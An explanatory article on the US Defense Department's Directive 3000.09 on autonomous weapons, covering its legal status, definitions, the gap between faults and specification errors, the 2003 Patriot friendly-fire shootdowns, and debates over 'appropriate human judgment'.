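# US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09: autonomy in weapon systems and unintended engagements

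## What the directive is and how faults differ from specification errors

Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's internal policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the original, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), in November 2012. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved its replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on January 25, 2023. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered another update within 90 days (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026, a commentary on the annual defense bill).

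According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defense policy outlet, the 2012 directive was the world's first policy on autonomous weapons, and people misread it in opposite ways. Advocacy groups seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon believed the directive banned them. The *Defense Primer* (2026) from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, states that US policy prohibits neither developing nor using such weapons.

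The directive requires designs to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Every weapon it covers must go through testing, and some also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. One of the directive's stated purposes is to minimize "failures" that could lead to "unintended engagements". The meaning of those two terms is important, as is whether an unintended engagement can happen without a failure.

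### Legal status

A directive is an internal order of the department. *DoW Issuances Program* (2026) sets the rules for writing one. (DoW stands for "Department of War", the department's secondary name since an executive order of September 2025.) A directive establishes policy, assigns responsibilities and delegates authority, and only the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary can approve it, except for some charters for subordinate offices. The rules limit most directives to 12 pages, but the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 has 24, including its glossary and references.

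Directive 3000.09 binds every organization in the Department of Defense, including the military services, the Joint Staff and the combatant commands that run operations. Lower-level rules draw their authority from it. The department's testing manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), cites it in its opening paragraph.

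The directive binds only the Department of Defense. The department's rules require it to use the Code of Federal Regulations when it wants to direct the public or other agencies. Directive 3000.09 therefore does not bind the CIA or a company that builds drones. It still affects the company as a seller, because the military services may support autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons only if they meet the directive's standards.

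The directive is department policy, not a statute. Basumallik and colleagues treat writing it into law as a step Congress could still take, and a Senate bill would do that for parts of it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. For now, the department can change the text without Congress. The office in charge of a directive reviews it every year and must check, among other things, that the policy agrees with "the policies of the current administration". The Department of War's standard timetable for reissuing a directive is 160 working days once a draft exists, but officials can negotiate a faster one. The Secretary can also set policy by memorandum, outside this process.

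Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 text replaces the older version's "shall" with "will" in some places, and the group reads "shall" as marking a legal obligation. A Pentagon official told a civil society briefing that the change only followed the department's style guide. The directive is internal policy either way, so the choice of verb probably matters less than the fact that only the chain of command can enforce it.

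In cases of "urgent military need", any of three Under Secretaries or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff may ask the Deputy Secretary to waive part of the directive. The 2023 text allows a waiver of the senior review, meaning the two rounds of approval by top officials and the criteria they apply, but not of the design and testing rules elsewhere in the document.

Congress has responded with laws that require the department to report what it does but do not give Congress a veto. The Congressional Research Service lists one that makes the Secretary notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, and another that requires yearly reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A third, passed in December 2025, covers waivers. The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance*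 (2025) gives the Secretary 30 days to report each waiver in writing, with the reason for it, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last.

### What the directive covers and what it leaves out

The 2023 text applies to the design, development, purchase, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It covers lethal and non-lethal force, whether kinetic (such as a warhead or bullet) or non-kinetic (such as electronic jamming).

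The exclusions are as follows:

- cyberspace capabilities, whether autonomous or semi-autonomous
- unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance drone
- unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator steers by hand, for example by wire or laser
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

The directive excludes mines, even though a mine might seem to be a crude autonomous weapon because it goes off under whoever steps on it, with no operator choosing the victim. The last exclusion could turn out to be the widest. On a plain reading, it exempts a planning program that gives a staff officer a list of possible targets, because the program itself fires nothing, even if an air strike follows from the list.

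A weapon does not need artificial intelligence to count as autonomous under the directive. When the department announced the 2023 text, an official told Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that not all autonomous weapons will use AI. A simple rule in a simple computer can be enough. According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive's categories depend on what the human operator does and very little on technical sophistication.

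### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An example would be a drone that circles over a desert and dives on any tank it finds, without anyone having to approve that particular tank.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects and engages targets by itself, but its operator can stop an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable. An example is a warship gun that tracks and shoots at incoming missiles while a sailor watches at a console and can order it to cease fire.

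A semi-autonomous weapon system must be intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a "fire and forget" missile, which guides itself to its target after a pilot selects a tank, launches the missile and turns away. A semi-autonomous weapon may also find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the ones the operator selects and time the shot.

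In common shorthand, the human is "out of the loop" for a fully autonomous weapon, "on the loop" for a supervised one and "in the loop" for a semi-autonomous one.

In the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system, the 2023 text limits "specific target group" to a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. It excludes general classes of targets and types of target, such as one model of tank. An operator who picks "those six tanks on the ridge" has therefore selected targets. Picking "any tank of that model" only describes them, so a weapon that then searches for matches is autonomous.

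The word "intended" also matters. Some homing munitions find their target only after launch, when the seeker in the nose switches on. These count as semi-autonomous because crews follow tactics and procedures that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the chosen targets in its field of view. The category therefore depends partly on how people use the weapon, since the same missile, fired carelessly, could home in on something nobody had chosen.

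### Failure and unintended engagement

The 2023 text defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. This includes unacceptable collateral damage, meaning harm beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement (orders on when and against whom forces may use force) and the commander's intent allow. The definition depends on what people intended, not on whether the machine was working properly.

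The directive defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss or degradation of "intended functionality", or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". Its open-ended list of possible causes includes human error, faulty human-machine interaction, malfunctions, degraded communications and software coding errors. It also includes enemy actions, such as cyberattacks, infiltration of the industrial supply chain, jamming, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals), decoys and other countermeasures. The last item is "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

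The 2023 text adds a sentence that the 2012 definition lacks. It says that minimizing failure means reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while ...", not achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". This makes safety a trade-off against military usefulness, but the directive gives no figure for what is acceptable. It assigns an Under Secretary to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

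The directive's glossary defines "failure" and "unintended engagement" separately, and its definition of an unintended engagement does not mention failure. However, a Federation of American Scientists notice published the week after the 2012 directive came out described an unintended engagement as "resulting from such a failure". That is a natural reading, because the directive's statement of purpose refers to failures that could lead to unintended engagements. But it assumes that something has to go wrong with the weapon before the weapon hits the wrong target.

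### A weapon that works and hits the wrong truck

Engineers would distinguish faults from specification errors, but the directive's glossary has no term for either. A fault occurs when hardware or software departs from its design, as with a broken sensor or a coding error. A specification error is a mistake in the target description, rule or objective that leads a system to do something its users did not want, even though it works as designed.

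To illustrate the difference, suppose an army wants to stop enemy rocket launchers from crossing a valley. Its engineers measure the launcher model's radar signature, the pattern in which it reflects radar waves, and load it into a small armed drone programmed to attack any vehicle in the valley with a matching signature. Some time after the commander releases the drone, a civilian truck drives into the valley carrying a well-drilling rig, with the long steel mast folded down over the cab. From above, the truck reflects radar just as the launcher does, so the drone dives on it and kills the driver.

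Nothing broke. The radar measured the truck accurately, and the software correctly matched the measurement to the stored pattern. The truck was inside the boundaries the commander had set, no enemy had jammed or deceived the drone, and the operator had followed the training exactly. Investigators could rebuild the drone, run it with the same truck, and get the same result every time.

The commander intended to attack launchers; call that set of vehicles L. The rule covered every vehicle with the signature; call that set S. If the drone attacks something outside S, it has broken its own rule, and that is a fault. A cracked antenna that makes a bus look like a match would do it. The drilling truck is inside S and outside L. The drone kept to its rule, and the rule was wrong. (The opposite gap, a launcher under netting that falls outside S, is a specification error as well. It costs the army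 a target, but nobody has used force against the wrong people.)

Faults and specification errors need different remedies. A mechanic can replace a cracked antenna, a programmer can fix a bug, and a second sensor can catch the errors of the first. None of these fixes would protect the truck driver, because the error is in the rule the drone follows. Unless that rule changes, making the drone more reliable makes it more likely to kill the driver. A sharper radar, for example, would find the truck more dependably and from further away.

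This drone is also autonomous under the directive's definition, because "any vehicle with this signature" describes a type of target rather than a specific group of targets. No one had to look at the truck before the drone attacked it.

### Verification and validation

The two kinds of mistake call for different checks. Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements, and validation checks that a system which meets them also does what its users need. SEBoK (2024), a reference work on systems engineering, describes this as the difference between building the system correctly and building the correct system for its intended use. NASA's guidance has engineers keep asking during design, "Are we building the right product for our users and other stakeholders?" Asking early helps because it is still practical to change direction then. Validation can begin on models, long before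 there is a finished product to test.

Suppose the drone's written requirement was "attack vehicles with this signature". A verification team plays it a thousand recorded radar returns and confirms that it attacks every match and nothing else. If the drilling truck is among the recordings, an attack on it counts as a pass. If the requirement had been "attack only launchers of this model", the same attack would count as a failure, and verification could have exposed the bad rule. Which check can find the mistake therefore depends on whether it is in the written requirement or in the drone's implementation of it.

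Validation might catch the error in either case, because it checks the drone's behavior against what the commander wanted. But if the test range holds only launchers, tanks and family cars, the drone will attack the launchers, ignore the cars and appear to work correctly. To catch the error, a tester would have to find out what else drives through that valley and then bring a drilling rig to the range.

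The directive requires verification and validation, along with realistic test and evaluation, for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon it covers. Its glossary spells out the abbreviation "V&V" but doesn't define either term.

The attack in the valley was clearly an unintended engagement, because the commander did not mean to attack a well driller. It is much less clear whether there was a failure. The drone performed as designed, though it may not have performed "as intended", depending on whose intention counts. A generous reader could count the engineers' oversight as human error, or the truck as an unanticipated situation, but most of the other listed causes are malfunctions or enemy actions. This leaves unclear whether the directive covers weapons that correctly follow a wrong instruction, or only hardware and software that breaks.

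## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both shootdowns fit the definition of an unintended engagement that the directive adopted nine years later, since nobody meant to fire on a friendly plane. The causes included a transponder that wasn't working, a target description that was too broad, a false radar track, and Army training that taught crews to trust the software.

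### How a Patriot battery picks a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station where a small crew watches the radar picture. When the radar tracks an object, the computer classifies it by its flight path and other characteristics and shows a symbol for that class on the screen. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve before the battery fires, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Crews can set a different mode for each type of threat, and in either mode they can abort a missile in flight.

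Under the directive's definitions, Patriot is a semi-autonomous weapon in the first mode and an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in the second. The 2012 text largely exempted defensive systems of the second kind from senior review.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defense against nuclear missiles that was designed to intercept them at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered. Early studies by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot since the late 1970s, found its software too "brittle" to handle unusual or ambiguous cases reliably. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that arrive too fast for a person to manage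 each step of the intercept.

In 2003, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on air defense radar emissions. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they guarded, and none of the missiles did any damage. The board judged the missile defense a substantial success.

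### The Tornado

The Tornado, tail number ZG710, was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when a Patriot missile hit it at 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23. Accounts differ on the date because it was still March 22 in Greenwich Mean Time. The pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, Dave Williams, died instantly.

The British inquiry, reported in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. They checked for a friendly identification signal and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in what they took to be self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed. According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes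 passed between classification and the destruction of the aircraft.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to approve the shot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive. His book *Army of None* (2018) describes the officer who made the decision, a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. She radioed other Patriot units to ask whether they saw the missile. None did, but their radars might have been in the wrong place to see it.

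A day or two later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed its radar with an anti-radiation missile, but nobody was hurt.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any shot. The Army ordered crews to use semi-automatic mode against anti-radiation missiles and to keep their launchers on standby. A battery on standby could track targets but could not fire until someone brought the launchers back to ready.

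On April 2, a Patriot radar showed a false track of an incoming ballistic missile. The track probably came from interference between Patriot radars, because the Army had strung its batteries out along the highway to Baghdad instead of spreading them over an area as usual. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either didn't know or had forgotten in the rush. As soon as a launcher was ready, it fired. No one had to approve the shot, although the crew could still have aborted it in flight.

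Two missiles flew to where the radar had placed the target and switched on their seekers. The missiles locked on to a nearby F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning from a mission near Karbala. White's identification signal was working, and Patriot's radar had correctly displayed the jet as an aircraft. UPI (2003) reported that White had written in his last e-mail home that avoiding American Patriots was one of his top concerns.

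The military took more than 20 months to release its findings on White's death. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that investigators attributed the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries. White's father, a combat pilot in Vietnam, did not want anyone punished.

### Criteria written for every missile in the world

The British board of inquiry listed eight factors that contributed to the loss of the Tornado. The first was the criteria that Patriot's computer used to recognize anti-radiation missiles. Programmers had based these on the many such missiles available worldwide, which made them what the board called "very broad". When the Tornado began descending toward the runway, its flight profile met the criteria. The board thought they should have been "much tauter" and reflected the known threat in Iraq.

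The Tornado shootdown closely resembles the imagined drone's attack on the well-drilling truck. The radar correctly measured the Tornado's flight, and the software correctly applied its rule. The rule covered every descending object with a certain profile, including some aircraft coming in to land. The board of inquiry did not report that the software had departed from its programming.

Narrower criteria would also have been risky, because an anti-radiation missile that fell outside them could have reached the battery and killed its crew. An army that doesn't know where it will fight next has good reason to load criteria that cover missiles from around the world. Those criteria might have been acceptable against an enemy with a varied arsenal and with few friendly planes in the air. The mistake was to keep them for Iraq, where friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science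 Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missile engagements in 30 days, or roughly 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

Across 41,000 flights, even a rare error is likely to happen. The Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 flights, a rate that would look excellent in most tests. But they fired at only 11 targets in the whole war, including those two aircraft, so 18 percent of their engagements were against their own side. Scharre reported that Army investigators called that rate unacceptable.

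### The silent transponder

In identification friend or foe (IFF), a radar sends a coded signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back the right reply. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used Mode 4, which is encrypted, and Mode 1, which is not. The Patriot battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes, perhaps because the battery had no direct link to its headquarters.

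Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 transponder before takeoff and found it working, but the British board found no firm evidence that it replied to any signal during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure, and some such failures produced no warning in the cockpit. Main and Williams therefore had no reason to follow the procedures for an aircraft without IFF.

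*Army of None* says the crew may have turned the transponder off over Iraq and forgotten to turn it back on. It also calls the safeguard "doubly broken", arguing that Patriot could not have read the signal anyway. The British board concluded instead that the navigator had not switched the transponder off, deliberately or by accident, and that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators for US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the transponder for the misidentification and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. On the day the British findings came out, a UK defense minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and listed the "wide classification criteria" alongside the transponder. The British account seems more convincing, because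 a dead transponder explains why the Tornado couldn't identify itself as friendly but not why the computer classified the aircraft as a missile.

The Defense Science Board saw a wider problem with IFF. Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had ever been determined enough to fix it.

### Why the operator did not catch the error

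The British account of the Tornado's loss suggests that the three safeguards that failed (the automated classification, IFF and the human operator) were closely linked, although Scharre described them as independent. If so, their failing together was less of a coincidence. The lack of an IFF reply was one of the characteristics the computer used to classify a track as hostile, so the dead transponder helped to produce the wrong symbol. The lieutenant's approval was a second check on the computer's conclusion, but she knew the threat mainly through that symbol and had little evidence that didn't come from the same computer.

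The British board described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from its headquarters, not that its weapons chose their own targets. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and its only contact was a radio relay through a neighboring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. If the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

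The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crews practiced on generic threats instead of false alarms or the threats specific to Iraq. The Defense Science Board accepted that operating the system largely automatically would make sense under a heavy missile attack, but considered it a poor fit for this war. An internal Army investigation criticized the Patriot community for a culture of "trusting the system without question".

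Hawley led the Army laboratory's study of the accidents and wasn't surprised by them. In 1992 he had drafted a paper warning about how people supervise automated air defenses, and a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong. After the 1991 war, the Army had reduced its operators' training and its crews' experience level in the common but mistaken belief that automation reduces the need for expertise. Training was largely rote drills, which prepared crews badly for situations the drills didn't cover.

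People are also poor at the job that automation leaves them. An operator who watches a screen for hours while nothing happens will be slow to notice a problem and slower still to understand it. The general in charge of Army air defense training described the work to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. (Experiments on trust in automated advice point to the same weakness.)

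Hawley also objected to blaming the people on duty. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for not aborting the missiles after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Faults, specification errors and human factors

The table sorts the main causes. "Human factor" here covers training, planning and procedures as well as decisions made on the night.

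| Cause | Aircraft | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for anti-radiation missiles too broad | Tornado | Specification error |
| Rules of engagement too weak to protect friendly aircraft | Tornado | Specification error, in the orders |
| Transponder gave no reply | Tornado | Fault |
| Mode 1 codes not loaded; no direct link to headquarters | Tornado | Human factor |
| Return route planned without regard to Patriot positions | Tornado | Human factor |
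| Crews trained to trust the system | Both | Human factor |
| Radar track of a missile that did not exist | F/A-18 | Fault, with reservations |
| "Ready" order given in automatic mode | F/A-18 | Human factor |
| Missiles locked on to a friendly jet | F/A-18 | Unsettled |

Two entries are hard to classify. The false track is closer to a fault, because a radar that shows a missile in an empty sky is not working as its designers intended. However, no part had broken, so one could also blame whoever failed to plan for radars so close together. The other entry is the missiles' choice of target. Hawley believed that the seekers found the nearest object when the reported missile turned out not to be there. Scharre had written a year earlier that Army investigators still did not know why the missiles chose their targets. If Hawley is right, the seekers probably worked as designed, and the error was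 in which targets the design allowed them to accept.

If the broad criteria were the written requirement, the software would have passed verification even when tested with the Tornado's flight path. The April 2 launch would also have passed, because a battery in automatic mode is supposed to fire at a ballistic missile once its launchers are ready. Tests with a single radar, or with several at their normal spacing, would not have revealed the false track. Weak rules of engagement and poor training are outside the scope of the software's requirements.

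A check can detect a failed transponder only after the failure, and the ground crew tested this one before it failed. There was also no cockpit warning. If the requirements did not include a warning for every kind of power failure, a transponder that failed without one would still have met them.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, argues more generally that software can meet every technical requirement and still fail the people who use it. It attributes these failures to a development process in which the military fixes requirements at the start and hears from operators only near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, followed this process.

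Better testing alone might not have prevented the Tornado shootdown, though. According to *Army of None*, operational testing before the war had already shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. Nobody corrected the problem or added it to the operators' training. Batteries had also repeatedly "fired" on friendly planes in exercises. Tests under realistic conditions had thus found the specification error that verification would miss.

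### What changed afterwards

The first remedy, standby status, contributed to the second accident. It gave the tactical director an extra step to take before firing, but in automatic mode that step also triggered firing. After White's death, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defense. Every shot now needed specific Air Force approval. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time for that, so the order effectively took Patriot out of combat. The batteries did not fire again during the invasion, and by luck no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

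The British board made 12 recommendations, including further study of how Tornado transponders fail and closer coordination over the use of airspace. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command added that every aircraft should test its IFF with a controller after takeoff, and that the cockpit warning should work in all failure modes. The Ministry of Defence published five of the recommendations. None of the five would narrow the criteria that the American software used to classify targets as missiles, though one would have British liaison officers follow up on what the US did.

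The US Defense Science Board called for repairing Mode 4, creating safe return corridors for aircraft, sharing radar data better, and changing software, displays and training to give operators more control. The Army added a layer of oversight to firing decisions, included cases like those of 2003 in its training, and taught crews how to question the computer's classification.

Accounts differ on how fully the Army fixed the problems behind the shootdowns. Scharre stated in 2016 that it had corrected them. Hawley was much less satisfied in a 2017 report, for which Scharre wrote the preface. He wrote that training was not substantially longer and that the Army still moved people out of crew positions before they became proficient. He also reported that tests of new Patriot software still produced incidents like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley's account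 deserves more weight because he had observed the crews and tests closely. *Machine Failing* adds that the reforms did little to change how the Army buys and develops such software.

### Did the accidents lead to the directive?

The two shootdowns involved several of the possible causes of failure listed in the Pentagon's 2012 directive, such as human error and degraded communications. But Scharre does not name the accidents as a reason for the policy in his 2016 report, in the preface to Hawley's paper or in the chapter of *Army of None* on how the directive works. He uses them as evidence that complex weapons will have accidents, and he cites the directive separately, as an attempt to make accidents rarer and less harmful. The Pentagon may have drawn on the shootdowns when it wrote the list, or the two may overlap only because automated weapons commonly fail in these ways.

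Scharre's descriptions of the accidents show how hard they are to classify as failures. In 2016 he listed Patriot's target identification among the things that failed. In *Army of None* he wrote that the system "did not fail, per se", because it tracked targets and shot them down when authorized. Both statements are defensible, because the computer followed its criteria but those criteria led it to the wrong aircraft.

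Hawley compared the directive to a legal requirement for "positive human control" that had applied to missile defenses such as Patriot for about 20 years. Nobody had clearly defined the term, he wrote. In his experience, the requirement had little effect on how the Army built or used these systems, and officials would say they had met it even when that meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station."

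## The 2012 directive and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The 2012 directive requires that a weapon's design leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment". Whether Hawley's "warm body" satisfies this requirement depends on what counts as judgment and when someone has to exercise it.

### The working group and Carter's signature

Scharre led the working group that drafted the directive while he was a civilian policy analyst in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, says the group considered how the department had used autonomy in weapons, what it had learned from this, and what might come next. An earlier US paper for the same talks, *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous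 Weapons Systems* (2017), says the directive's definitions came from looking at existing weapons.

The lessons probably included those of the Patriot shootdowns. In 2018 the United States told the Geneva talks that studies of such accidents had shown how often failures result from operator error, and gave this as the reason for the directive's rules on training. This statement ties the shootdowns to the directive more firmly than Scharre's accounts do, but it came six years after the directive. It is also a selective reading of the accidents, since the first factor on the British board's list was the computer's broad criteria.

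The directive was meant to clarify the rules for weapon developers. In *Army of None*, Scharre explains that it leaves developers free to use autonomy in ways consistent with existing practice. He compares this to a green light, which covers homing munitions, supervised defensive systems such as the Navy's Aegis, and non-lethal systems that jam enemy radars. New uses of autonomy get a yellow light, meaning that senior officials must review them first.

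Bob Work, Deputy Secretary of Defense from 2014 to 2017, thought the directive described the arsenal of 2012 more than it set rules. In C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019), he recalled that the department's only autonomous weapon at the time was the Miniature Air-Launched Decoy, a jammer. The directive therefore permitted autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

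Carter signed the directive on November 21, 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a preemptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. The two groups' *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called the directive "in effect a moratorium", with the possibility of waivers. Scharre's more permissive reading fits the text better, because the directive sends lethal autonomous weapons to senior officials for approval and does not tell them to refuse.

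Scharre himself told C4ISRNET that the directive set out a process for reviewing weapons but left open what the department's policy on human control was.

### A requirement on design

The rule requires engineers to design the weapon so that people can exercise judgment, but it can't make anyone do so. A drone could therefore meet the design requirement and still be released by a commander who gave the matter no thought. A separate paragraph requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates one of these weapons to act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

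The 2012 directive gave the requirement some practical content. A weapon's interface had to be readily understandable to trained operators, give them "traceable feedback on system status" and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The military services had to certify that operators were trained to exercise appropriate levels of judgment. When a weapon needed senior review, officials had to confirm before development that its design included the capabilities needed for such judgment. Before fielding, they had to confirm that the weapon, its interface, doctrine and training had demonstrated those capabilities.

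All of this still depends on the word "appropriate", which the directive does not define. Frank Kendall, who was the Pentagon's acquisition chief under President Obama and would have been one of the three reviewing officials, admitted this to Scharre in an interview for *Army of None*. Kendall wondered whether the human intervention should come at the act of using lethal force or at "the acceptance of the rules that you set for identifying something as hostile". He didn't have an answer, and he told Scharre that no weapon had yet come close to requiring one.

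Kendall's two options would give very different protection against a specification error. A person who must judge each attack has a chance to notice that a particular target shouldn't be attacked, but if a person only has to accept the rule, someone has to find any mistake in it before the weapon encounters the target.

### How the United States interprets the phrase

The 2018 Geneva paper is the fullest official explanation of the phrase. In it, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of human judgment suits every context. The right level can vary by weapon, by kind of warfare, and even by function within the same weapon. Sometimes less human involvement is more appropriate. The paper's examples are Phalanx (a rapid-fire gun that defends ships), Aegis and Patriot, which can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a gunner working by hand.

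The paper also distinguishes judgment over the use of force from control over the weapon. An operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgment, approving its recommendations by "reflexively pressing a button". Automation can also improve judgment by taking over basic tasks and leaving the operator more time to understand the situation. Taking control away from a person can even serve that person's intentions. The paper gives the example of an Air Force system that takes the controls when a plane is about to fly into the ground and returns them once the danger has passed.

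On this reading, people can exercise their judgment well before a weapon fires, in planning, in choosing the weapon, and in setting limits on when and where it operates. A commander might confine an autonomous weapon to the grounds of an enemy headquarters, much as an artillery commander fires at an area that is itself a lawful target. Designers might also equip it to detect only a "signature" specific to military objects, such as enemy radar signals. The weapon doesn't have to make any legal assessment of the target, because the commander remains responsible for that. The United States described this as "a deliberate decision to permit weapons that are programmed to make 'decisions'" about targeting.

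Time limits matter because a commander's judgment can go out of date. The paper notes that if the two sides agree to a ceasefire after a commander authorizes an attack, the attack could become an unintended engagement even though it hits the target the commander chose. The 2012 directive therefore requires a weapon to stop or ask an operator for further input if it can't finish an engagement within the intended time.

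The US had taken a similar position two years earlier in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016), which prefers the term "judgment" because the relationship between people and machines extends throughout a weapon's development and use. (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems, and the CCW is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the Geneva talks take place.) In *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), the US went further and listed, as one use of autonomy, engaging specific targets that the commander did not know about when activating the weapon.

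Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for 2023, has given examples of how this might work. In the simplest, from *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), a commander authorizes the use of force and a pilot launches a missile where no communications are possible, so nobody can overrule it after launch. The missile turns on its seeker, finds a target with a computer vision algorithm and destroys it. Horowitz counts two human judgments, the commander's and the pilot's. His harder example is a future drone aircraft that a commander sends out to attack enemy bombers. The drone picks the bombers and launches the missiles, and the commander who authorized the mission is responsible.

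Horowitz defines appropriate judgment as "an informed human decision before the use of force". The word "informed" matters because somebody decides to launch almost every weapon, so almost any weapon would meet a requirement for a human decision alone. The people applying the directive must determine how much the commander needs to know about what the weapon will treat as a target.

### No rule that a human must be in the loop

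The directive does not require a human "in the loop", meaning a person who selects or approves each target. Horowitz writes that the phrase was intentionally left out. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy does use the phrase, committing the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Under the 2012 directive, if an armed drone or other unmanned platform loses contact with its operator, its semi-autonomous weapons must not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. This keeps a semi-autonomous weapon from becoming autonomous when an enemy jams its radio. It doesn't prevent the Department of Defense from deliberately building an autonomous weapon and submitting it for review.

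Senior officers have nevertheless believed that the policy requires more human control than it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary by Gregory Allen, gives two examples from 2021. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for the Pentagon's counter-drone defenses, said that department policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorize an engagement. General Mike Murray, head of Army Futures Command, thought current policy required a human in the decision cycle for any lethal effect against a person. Allen wrote that Pelini was "simply wrong" and found his mistake remarkable, because the directive expressly exempts some of the defenses he was developing from the senior review.

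Critics of the Pentagon have made the same mistake. In its 2013 review, Human Rights Watch praised the directive for recognizing a "basic requirement" to keep a person "in the loop" for decisions to use lethal force.

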